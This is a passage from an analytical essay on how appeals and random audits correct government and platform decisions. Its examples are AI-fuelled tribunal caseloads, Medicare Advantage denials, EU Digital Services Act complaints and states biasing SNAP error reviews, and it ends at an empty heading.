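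The number of appeals can also rise because more people apply or because the authority refuses more of them. In *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) tried to separate these causes for British tribunals. Appeals about support for children with special educational needs rose from 7.7 per 100 initial requests in 2016–17 to 18.1 in 2025–26, but the IFS attributed about 60% of the growth in appeals to families making more requests and only about 40% to the higher appeal rate. AI could account for some of that 40%, but so could families' success at the tribunal, where they have won close to 100% of these appeals for more than a decade. In asylum cases, the share of refused people who appealed stayed fairly stable, apart from a spike in 2021 and 2022. The asylum tribunal's workload grew partly because the Home Office, the interior ministry, began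 deciding its old cases much faster.

The caseload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, has been rising for longer. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) quotes figures from the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher. The Commission used to receive slightly more than 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and Hatcher expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. Cases were also taking longer to resolve, despite efforts to increase capacity. Hatcher said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause.

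Tomlinson and Meers are more cautious. They think it is unclear whether, where and how far AI is causing caseloads to rise, and they point out that local factors such as new legislation often matter. In August 2024, Australian employees gained a right to ignore unreasonable contact outside working hours, which they can enforce through the Commission. Dismissals during an economic slowdown could also increase the number of cases. Still, an increase of well over half within about three years is unusual, and Hatcher's explanation is plausible. It would be more convincing with evidence on which kinds of case grew and how many applicants had used AI. The Commission has started to change its forms so that applicants must disclose whether they used it.

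Individual employees in Britain brought 14,000 claims to employment tribunals in April to June 2026, 28% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. The tribunals closed 6,100 such claims, 6% fewer than a year earlier, so part of their backlog comes from their lower output. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) presents AI as the reason for the surge, but *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the judges describe AI's contribution to the complexity of claims as anecdotal.

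Looking only at volume can be misleading. In Australia's Federal Court, the number of cases from people representing themselves rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's statistics do not link this to AI. County courts in England and Wales received 571,250 claims in April to June 2026, the most in any quarter since at least 2009. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice thought the likely cause was a rise in claims over parking on private land. Schmitz and colleagues count Britain's online service for money claims among their more serious cases of possible flooding, but the rise in parking claims suggests that at least part of the surge may have little to do with people using chatbots.

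The size of a backlog also depends on how quickly a tribunal works. The IFS counted nearly 330,000 open appeals against public bodies in early 2026, a record. The social security and immigration tribunals now close about half as many cases per sitting day as in the early 2010s. The IFS estimated that about 13% more capacity would have prevented the rise in the social security backlog since 2021–22. That estimate covers the period before the latest jump in appeals, so the tribunal would need more now. But it suggests that the tribunal was already short of capacity before the jump, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

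### Deserving, mistaken or dishonest appellants

AI could increase the number of appeals in three ways that call for different responses. It could help people with good cases who would otherwise have given up. It could encourage people who mistakenly believe they have a good case. Or it could help people who know they are not entitled to anything but file anyway, perhaps with forged evidence.

In the running example, an appeal is of the first kind if a chatbot finds a stranger's wages on the claimant's file. The agency should welcome such an appeal because it identifies a wrongful refusal and possibly a faulty data match. If there are many, the agency needs more reviewers and, above all, fewer wrong decisions. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even maintain, procedures that discourage people from claiming what the law gives them. In those cases, a surge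 of deserving appeals would reveal existing errors.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, until recently the senior civil judge in England and Wales, described how the first two kinds can arise together. In a lecture quoted by Tomlinson and Meers, he said that almost every individual without a lawyer now uses AI, and that a chatbot can turn a mass of documents into an arguable claim for free. The cost of lawyers used to limit the number of claims. It kept out people who had good cases but no money, and lawyers also talked some people out of bad cases.

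A mistaken appellant needs a clear explanation and a quick answer. Local Government Lawyer reports a possible example of such an appellant from the High Court. In the same week, Mr Justice Kimblin noticed the unusual word "academicity", formatted in the same way, in the papers of two people without lawyers. He worried that AI had contributed to one claimant's argument without reference to the most important earlier judgments, but accepted that he might be wrong. An argument like that wastes the court's time, but the person who submits it may sincerely believe it.

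Dishonest appellants are different because they can use a clearer explanation to improve a false claim. The court or agency has to check the evidence with someone other than the appellant. In Brazil, people have tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and the authorities responded with tools to detect the fakes. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, warned that AI-generated documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*). Yet the lower immigration tribunal received 21% fewer appeals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier. If the Upper Tribunal is right, the danger comes from false evidence in individual cases, which a fall in the number of appeals does not prevent.

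The evidence so far points mainly to the first two kinds. In most of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, ordinary people were acting in good faith. Some cases involved individuals trying to cheat for personal gain, and a few involved organised campaigns, mainly mass requests for government documents and mass challenges to voter registrations. But "good faith" covers both deserving and mistaken people, and the study did not measure how many of them were right. The permission figures suggest that many of the new judicial review claimants are mistaken. They are weaker evidence about dishonesty, because a judge who finds a claim "totally without merit" is assessing the argument, not the claimant's motives. Nobody yet knows how many of the new benefits appellants have good cases.

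A capable adversary is also harder to find in statistics like these than an incompetent one. A forged certificate becomes evidence of abuse only if the tribunal detects it. If the tribunal believes it, the case counts as a successful appeal, like one from a person who was entitled to the money. A stable success rate could therefore mean that the new appeals are as good as the old ones, or that tribunals are accepting some fabricated evidence. To find out which, someone would have to check the documents in a sample of successful appeals with the doctors and employers who supposedly wrote them.

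### How governments have responded

Governments responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In 14 cases they made filing more difficult or expensive. Australia, for instance, considered bringing back fees for requests for government documents. In 13 cases they redesigned part of a service, though the changes were minor, such as a South Korean tool for checking whether a case number is genuine. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools of their own, mostly to handle a single step. Schmitz and colleagues thought the responses appeared effective but did not measure the results.

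They expect governments to rely mostly on friction in an emergency, because a fee or a limit on filings takes much less time to introduce than a new computer system. But friction mainly deters poorer people and those less comfortable with technology, whatever the merits of their cases, and a determined adversary may pay the fee. Many jurisdictions also forbid charging people to apply for welfare. The immigration tribunal in Britain already charges for appeals, and 17% of the appeals it closed in April to June 2026 ended because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. It is unclear from the statistics how many of those appellants would have won.

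Verified digital identity is a more precise tool, because an agency that knows who is filing can limit each person's attempts without charging anyone. Schmitz and colleagues recommend it for the services most at risk. It would stop one claimant from filing seven appeals under seven names, but the claimant could still attach a forged letter to their one permitted appeal.

Governments have also reduced backlogs by restricting appeals. According to the IFS, the number of open appeals against British public bodies reached 313,000 in 2013, long before chatbots, and fell to 140,000 in 2014. It fell mainly because reforms to the two largest tribunals removed some rights of appeal and sent other cases elsewhere. Since 2013, most people who want to appeal a benefits decision have first had to ask the department that made it to reconsider. In 2026 the Home Office proposed replacing the current immigration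 tribunal with independent adjudicators.

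## How well do individual appeals correct errors without a flood?

A flood of appeals can't remove more error correction than appeals provided before it. American health insurance has unusually good data on how much they provide, because the government requires many insurers to report how often they refuse care, how many patients appeal, and how many of those patients win.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

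Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed sum per patient to cover them. An insurer therefore saves money when it refuses care. Insurers usually require prior authorization for expensive treatment, meaning the doctor must get approval first. Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but the national figures do not show which denials involved it.

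In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered (about 380,000). Appeals changed about 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million denials stood because nobody appealed them. The success rate has been above 80% every year since 2019, when people appealed only 7.5% of denials.

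KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded in 2025, compared with 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it does not show that appeals have become less successful since 2024.

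### What a high success rate leaves open

The 2024 figures do not show that four out of five denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people refused. In the running example, suppose that only 1,000 of the 5,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and nobody else does. Reviewers who reverse 80% of wrongful refusals will grant 800 of these appeals. The success rate is then 80%, although only 5% of all refusals were wrong, and 4,200 wrongful refusals remain. If all 5,000 appealed, the success rate would still be 80%, but 4,000 wrongful refusals would be corrected instead of 800. The success rate therefore doesn't show how many refusals are wrong or how many of the wrong ones get corrected.

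The Medicare Advantage figures alone are compatible with almost any error rate. Assuming every reversal was right, the share of 2024 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to about 98%, if every unchallenged denial was wrong.

Narrowing this down requires examining denials that nobody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the inspector general of the US health department, does so for a random sample of denials by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's rules reviewed the files, joined by physicians when a case depended on medical need. The report estimates that 13% of prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, more than 80% of appeals succeeded.

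If people appealed 7.5% of denials and won about four-fifths of the time, insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals corrected only about half of the 13%. This comparison is rough because the sample covers one week and only large insurers. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the original denial may have been right on the evidence available at the time.

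Some errors in the inspector general's sample had causes that could affect other cases. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old who could not walk safely with a cane, because its criteria allowed only one such device every five years. An appeal could have got this patient a walker, but the five-year limit would still have applied to everyone else. Another insurer traced a wrongly denied payment to a programming mistake that may have affected 163 other payment requests. It discovered the mistake only after the inspector general asked for the file.

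Success rates also differ greatly between types of care. The table shows what happened to requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. The figures are the inspector general's, as compiled in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
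|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients who appealed a nursing facility denial were more than twice as likely to win as those who appealed a long-term care hospital denial. But appeals reversed a similar share of all denials of each type, because people contested nursing facility denials less often.

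In the table, success rates fall as more people appeal, as we would expect if people with the strongest cases are the most likely to appeal. Other figures don't fit this explanation. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, the lowest share among the large insurers, and also had the lowest success rate, at 51%. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires prior authorization for few services, people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals.

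Insurers may also reverse denials that they still consider correct. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there counts against the insurer in the government's quality ratings. KFF points out that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the denial itself. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic review, which may help explain why appeals against them succeed less often.

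The 95% success rate for nursing facilities is nevertheless hard to explain without many wrong denials. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and it was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, had processed half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. A regulator who sees that pattern can investigate the contractor, which would also help patients who never appealed. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data detailed enough to reveal such patterns.

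### Can appeals make a system less accurate?

Appeals that miss half the errors may still be much better than no appeals, but they can also be worse, as Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and, for general readers, in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*.

Huq argues from three premises that appeals can raise the total number of errors and leave more of the harm with disadvantaged people. First, on tasks suited to both, a well-built predictive tool usually makes fewer mistakes than a person, so a reviewer who overrides it may introduce more errors than they remove. Second, people with money and education are more likely to appeal, whether or not the decision was wrong. Third, people challenge only results they dislike, so errors in their favour go uncorrected.

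In 2020, the International Baccalaureate cancelled final exams for 175,000 students because of the pandemic and estimated their grades, partly from statistical data. Huq imagines that most complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, and that fallible reviewers raise some of those grades. If the original estimates also favoured wealthier schools, students there whose grades were too high would keep them, because they would have no reason to complain.

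Huq therefore proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". An auditor or ombudsman would enforce it by examining how often the tool errs, who bears the errors, and whether its designer could have built a better one with the available technology.

The evidence for the first premise comes largely from criminal justice. In several studies, probation officers who departed from a statistical risk score made the predictions less accurate. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Huq acknowledges that these differences do not by themselves prove that advisory guidelines are worse.

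But an appeal can bring in a fact that the tool lacked, which these overrides usually did not. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one official looked into it. Huq argues that we should judge human review by all the errors it removes and creates, not by one such case. That seems right, but we cannot use studies of probation officers predicting future crimes to work out whether review removes more errors than it creates in benefits appeals, where a reviewer can ask an employer whether the claimant ever worked there.

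The first premise also depends on the tool being good. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS software on its own flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of these accusations were false. When officials worked with the software, the rate of false accusations was about half as high, at roughly 44%. Huq remarks that even this is not much better than flipping a coin, and asks whether any affordable system could have detected fraud accurately.

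In the running example, with a false reversal rate of 10%, appeals do the harm Huq describes and create more errors than they remove once more than 40,000 correctly refused people appeal alongside the 5,000 wrongly refused. Fewer than 18% of appeals would then succeed. Success rates in American health insurance are mostly well above 18%, so appeals there probably remove more errors than they create. This inference would fail if insurers grant appeals without much regard to their merits, which quality ratings might encourage them to do.

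Huq's second premise, that wealthier people appeal more, is plausible, but the essay presents it as a prediction, without measurements. AI could reduce this difference by giving poorer people some of the help that others buy from lawyers.

### Decisions that an appeal does not reach

Online platforms moderate content by deciding what users may post and how widely it spreads. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Evelyn Douek (2022) criticised lawmakers for treating this process like a series of court cases about individual posts. Her objection would apply even if reviewers never made a mistake.

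Douek argues that the speed and scale of online speech make moderation more than the sum of many separate rulings. The most important decisions come earlier, when a platform designs its rules, ranking and automated filters and chooses which kinds of mistake to tolerate. An appeal reviews one post after the event, so it cannot change those choices. Douek concludes that adding more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre" and that lawmakers should regulate the earlier decisions directly.

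Suppose a platform's software removes a post when it is 90% confident that the post breaks a rule, and an engineer lowers the threshold to 70%. The software will then remove many more posts that break no rule. Each user can appeal the removal of their own post, but none can appeal the new threshold, and most will never know that it changed. The benefits agency's threshold τ raises the same problem.

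In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a 2023 reply in the Harvard Law Review Forum, Kate Klonick accused Douek of attacking a simplified picture that no scholar had drawn. Douek had based this "standard picture" on eight works, one of them by Klonick, without explaining the selection. Klonick argued that researchers had described moderation as a complex system for two decades, and that Douek had not shown that scholarship was to blame for lawmakers' interest in individual cases.

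This part of the reply is mainly about who deserves credit and blame, and it does not refute Douek's point about earlier decisions. Klonick agrees that the problems are systemic. Her stronger objection is that individual decisions are essential parts of the system. She feared that presenting the two approaches as alternatives would endanger procedural protections that users had only recently won. She also objected that Douek's reforms would give a government agency power over the least visible parts of speech moderation.

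Douek's premises show that appeals are insufficient, but not that they should be abolished. They are compatible with keeping appeals and adding duties that cover design.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU combined the two in its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022. Article 20 lets users complain to a platform, free of charge, about almost any moderation decision. Under Article 21, they can take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently file manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a time.

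The systemic duties apply to the largest platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create for matters such as elections, public health and fundamental rights, including risks from their moderation and recommendation systems. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Under Article 37, independent auditors check at least once a year whether these companies comply with the Act, including its rules on complaints.

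*Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* (Eder 2024) explains how these duties complement one another. Individual remedies let users contest a platform's decision to show their posts to fewer people, as well as a decision to remove them. But a ranking system may harm public debate without any individual victim who has a decision to appeal, and risk assessment is meant to address that kind of harm. Eder hopes for a "virtuous loop" in which platforms assess their risks, auditors and regulators review the results, and civil society groups gradually help to define what platforms must do. Eder proposed this before the platforms had published their first assessments.

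Regulators can also use systemic powers to protect individual appeals. The European Commission has examined whether platforms' appeal systems meet the Act's requirements, and platforms can be fined up to 6% of global revenue for shortcomings, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

Individual complaints have changed many decisions. By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms had reversed 30% of them (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of the very large platforms. In the latest half-yearly figures, for July to December 2025, platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of complaints with a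 disclosed outcome.

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| All with disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. As with Medicare Advantage, the reversal rates do not show how often the original decisions were wrong. YouTube's rate may be lower than TikTok's because it makes fewer mistakes, attracts weaker complaints or is less willing to admit errors. On the shopping sites, sellers have a financial reason to complain and may only need to supply a missing document to get a decision reversed.

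Very few users go on to an outside body. They submitted 14,989 disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided. The European Commission put that rate at 52% for disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, so it depends heavily on the period and the platforms covered. Platforms may also have lost some disputes because they failed to respond. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, found that platforms often stonewalled when it asked them to correct a decision.

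Article 20 also covers a platform's refusal to remove something that a user has reported. This partly answers Huq's point that nobody contests errors in the other direction. In the benefits example, no one appeals against the 4,000 wrongful approvals, but the target of an abusive post has a strong reason to challenge a decision to leave it up. But such complaints may have a poor chance of success. Pascal Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, cited the experience of HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse, in a question to the Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). HateAid won 24% of its internal complaints in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

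Platforms suspended complainants 1.65 million times for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1.52 million of these suspensions, more than one for every five complaints it decided. That rate is surprising for a measure aimed at people who complain frequently. YouTube may be counting something different from other platforms, or applying the rule very strictly. Suspension limits repeated attempts, which the benefits agency might also want to do, but an adversary can open another account, and a suspended user may be unable to complain about a real mistake that happens later.

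The volume of complaints also raises the question of how much human attention each one can receive. Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that this does not oblige a person to read every complaint. Moderators already work under quotas that leave little time for thought, and people tend to defer to software, so moderators given more cases to review could simply approve the software's decisions. Griffin and Stallman would have a smaller, better-paid staff examine representative samples of decisions and use what they learn to improve the software. They make an exception for people who lose their whole account, who they say should generally be able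 to appeal to a person and discuss the case.

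## What can a random audit find that appeals miss?

Appeals cover only decisions that somebody chose to contest. In an aggregate audit, the auditor picks decisions at random, so the sample can include wrongful approvals as well as refusals that nobody would have appealed.

At the benefits agency, the auditor would have a computer draw one random sample of refusals and another of approvals from the full list of last year's 300,000 decisions. Caseworkers who do not know the original results would then gather evidence and decide each sampled claim again. The share of sampled decisions found to be wrong is an estimate of the error rate. The auditor would also look for the causes of the errors, and someone with authority over the agency would order it to remove those causes.

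The caseworkers have to ask the employer for new evidence. If they only reread the file, they would find the stranger's wages there and agree that the claimant earned too much. They would miss all 3,000 refusals caused by the faulty data match and report an error rate of at most 2%, when the true rate is 5%.

The list of decisions also has to be complete. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), New York City relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. An auditor working from those reports cannot sample decisions made by a tool that an agency left out.

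### How many decisions to check

If the error rate is *p* and the auditor wants to estimate it to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the required sample is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 1,825. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the estimates would fall between 4% and 6%. The auditor doesn't know *p* in advance, so the calculation has to use a guess or an estimate from a small trial sample.

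The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of refusals, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. An agency with ten million refusals would need about 1,825 reviews, roughly the same as an agency with 100,000. At $200 each, those reviews would cost $365,000, compared with $20 million for reviewing all 100,000 refusals.

The auditor would expect to find about 91 wrongful refusals in the sample. About 55 of them would come from the faulty data match, and a mistake repeated that often would be hard to overlook. Approvals have an error rate of 2%, so a sample of 753 approvals gives the same margin of error of one percentage point and should contain about 15 wrongful approvals.

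The agency can correct the 91 refusals in the sample, but the audit does not identify the other 4,900 or so people the agency wrongly refused. Engineers can search the records for more people affected by the data match. The case-specific errors share no pattern to search for, so nearly 2,000 people would still have to appeal to get their money. An annual audit can also leave a new fault undetected for months, while an alarm based on complaints might go off within weeks.

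### Small groups

An accurate overall estimate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 1% of refused claimants speak a minority language, and 10% of the refusals in this group are wrong, twice the overall rate. A random sample of 1,825 refusals will include about 18 from this group. There is about a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) that none of those 18 is wrong, and the auditor would then see no sign of the problem.

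Even finding the expected two errors would not prove much, because a group with the ordinary 5% error rate would have two or more errors among 18 refusals about 23% of the time.

The usual remedy is to sample each group separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. Checking 278 of the minority-language group's 1,000 refusals would give its error rate to within three points. The auditor must then weight each group by its real size when calculating the overall rate. If the auditor pooled these 278 cases with 1,825 from everyone else without weighting them, the combined error rate would be about 5.6% instead of 5%.

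Stratified sampling works only for groups that the auditor has thought of and can identify from the records. The agency may well record a claimant's language, but it does not record the care arrangement that its form leaves out, so nobody can sample claimants with that arrangement separately.

### When auditors make mistakes

Auditors are fallible too, and their mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose they catch 90% of the wrongful refusals they examine (*s* = 0.90) but also wrongly flag 5% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.05). With a true error rate of 5%, the rate they report will be

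*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25%.

The audit nearly doubles the apparent error rate because correct refusals outnumber wrongful ones 19 to 1, which leaves many more chances to flag a correct refusal than to miss a wrongful one. Slightly more than half of the flagged refusals are correct, so an agency that reversed all of them would create more errors than it removed.

If the auditor knows *s* and *f*, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

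*p* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 5%.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,825 refusals, the margin of error grows from one percentage point to about 1.6, and restoring the one-point margin would require about 4,460 refusals.

The formula is also sensitive to mistakes about *f*. If auditors really flag only 3% of correct refusals but the agency assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is about 2.8% instead of the correct 5%. The agency therefore has to measure its auditors' accuracy, for example by giving them cases whose right answers it has already carefully established.

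### Quality control in US food assistance

The United States has long used random audits in its main food aid programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme. According to USDA's page *SNAP Quality Control*, states re-examine about 50,000 cases a year in total, and the department reviews about half of those again. States must make up underpayments to households and recover overpayments.

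The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together as a share of benefit dollars. USDA (2026) put it at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025. Most of this was overpayment, at 9.28% of benefits, according to Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) in *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. They work for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that wants Congress to repeal the new penalties for errors. They also say that most overpaid households qualified for some benefit and that most errors are honest mistakes.

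States also use the reviews to look for causes. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) describes a survey of state agencies, which found that recipients and administrators seem to make about equal shares of the mistakes. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) reports that models predict errors considerably better when they include a household's benefit as a share of the maximum. It also warns that states could increase hunger if they use these predictions imprecisely.

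### How states managed their samples

For years, many of the published error rates were too low because states biased their own reviews. States with low or rapidly improving rates earned federal bonuses, totaling more than $220 million between 2004 and 2015, and states with high rates risked penalties. In a 2015 audit of eight states, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that private consultants had trained reviewers to avoid reporting errors. Seven of the states had hired a consultant themselves, and their reported error rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before the hiring to the year after.

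| State | Consultant hired | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 2004 | 8.77% | 4.94% |
| Nebraska | 2005 | 5.60% | 4.45% |
| Florida | 2007 | 8.59% | 4.15% |
| Wisconsin | 2009 | 7.38% | 1.11% |
| Texas | 2010 | 6.90% | 2.13% |
| Maryland | 2012 | 6.06% | 3.40% |
| Vermont | 2014 | 9.66% | 2.58% (preliminary) |

The main technique was to examine a case further only if the first check had found an error. One reviewer found that a household earned more than it had reported, then reduced the error by helping the household find prescription costs it had never claimed. Others asked for extra pay slips, hoping that the new average income would reduce the error. Each step could look like careful work, but reviewers did not check as thoroughly when a case seemed correct, where further checks might have revealed new errors.

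The federal food agency objected that the inspector general had not documented other possible reasons for the lower rates. The inspector general accepted that other factors may have contributed but found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden drops.

Later admissions support the inspector general. *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* (Department of Justice, 2017) reports that Virginia admitted a consultant had trained the state's reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. Reviewers who objected said their manager had threatened to dismiss them. *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million* (Department of Justice) reports that Wisconsin admitted to asking recipients leading questions and discouraging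 them from cooperating, so that it could drop their cases. When Mississippi settled similar claims, the Northside Sun reported that six other states that had used the same consultant had already paid.

Dropping a few cases can greatly change an audit's result. If the benefits agency removed 46 of the 91 wrongful refusals from its sample of 1,825, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 2.5%, even though 97.5% of the sample would remain. A larger sample would not help if the agency dropped half of the errors from it too. An outside auditor can limit this distortion by drawing the sample, keeping a copy of the list, and calculating the error rate twice, first counting all the missing decisions as right and then counting them all as wrong. Here the range would be 2.5% to 5%.

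The second, federal review should have caught the states' manipulation. But Wisconsin left verifying information out of the documents it gave federal reviewers, and the inspector general considered federal oversight inadequate. More fundamentally, states were auditing themselves with money at stake. One state's SNAP director called the bias "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money". A National Academy panel had recommended in 1987 that only the federal government carry out the reviews, and the inspector general asked the food agency to consider this again.

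USDA found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national SNAP payment error rate for 2015 (USDA, *SNAP Payment Error Rates*). It published no rate for 2016 either. It introduced regular checks of the states' procedures, which USDA (2018) describes as new controls against statistical bias, but states still carry out the first review. The next national rate, for 2017, was 6.3%, up from 3.66% in 2014. The department attributed the apparent increase to better measurement, according to FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported*.

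### What states now stand to lose

The financial stakes are now much higher. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but from October 2027 most states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of it, depending on the error rate. Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that this will cost states about $9 billion in fiscal year 2028. In 2010, a state that biased its reviews could win a bonus of a few million dollars, while California could now owe $1.9 billion.

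States with error rates of at least 13.33% get a delay, so Alaska, with the highest rate at 23.15%, will pay nothing in the first year. New York's rate was 13.18%, 0.15 points too low for the delay, so it could owe about $1.15 billion that year.

The states' samples are too small to measure such a small difference. Each state reviews about 940 cases on average, and by the formula above, a 13% error rate in a sample of that size has a margin of about two points. The SNAP margin will be somewhat different because the rate is a share of dollars instead of cases, but 0.15 points is almost certainly within it. Which states pay may therefore depend on chance, and a state near a threshold could gain a lot by changing the results of a few reviews.

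The payment error rate also leaves out wrongful refusals. Reviewers check a separate sample of refused and terminated cases, but Bergh and Rosenbaum point out that states face no comparable penalty for those errors. A state can therefore lower its payment error rate by making benefits harder to get.

In the running example, suppose the agency demands more documents and so refuses another 2,000 people who were not entitled and 20,000 who were. The error rate among approvals falls from 2% to 1.1%, but wrongful refusals rise from 5,000 to 25,000. An auditor who looked only at approvals would report an improvement.

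Bergh and Rosenbaum think something like this is already happening. Arizona began demanding more documents after Congress passed the law in July 2025, and some applicants reportedly had to find someone to sign a statement that nobody else lived in their home. The number of people receiving SNAP in Arizona fell by more than half in ten months. But the law also made some people ineligible, and the state had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers, so we can't tell from the drop how many people lost benefits because Arizona wanted a lower error rate.

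### Forged evidence

A capable adversary gains less from an audit of refusals than from an appeal, because nobody can volunteer for a random sample. A correctly refused claimant has less than a 2% chance of being selected, no matter how many documents an AI system could write for them.

Forgery is more of a problem among approvals, because evidence that fooled the agency may fool the auditor too. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 wrongful approvals rest on forged letters that the auditor also believes. The audit will show an error rate of about 1.5% instead of 2%. If 10,000 more people get benefits with equally good forgeries the next year, the true error rate will rise to 6.7%, but the audit will show a slight fall, to 1.4%.

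The correction formula does not solve this problem. To measure how many errors its auditors catch, the agency uses cases whose right answers it knows, and these exclude any case where a forgery has fooled everyone.

The auditor can instead get evidence that the applicant does not control, by calling the employer on an independently obtained number or asking the bank directly. This takes longer, but it is affordable for a small sample. At $1,000 per case, checking 753 approvals would cost $753,000, compared with $200 million for all 200,000. As with appeals, this kind of check works less well for facts such as who provides care at home.

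### Hiring audits in New York City

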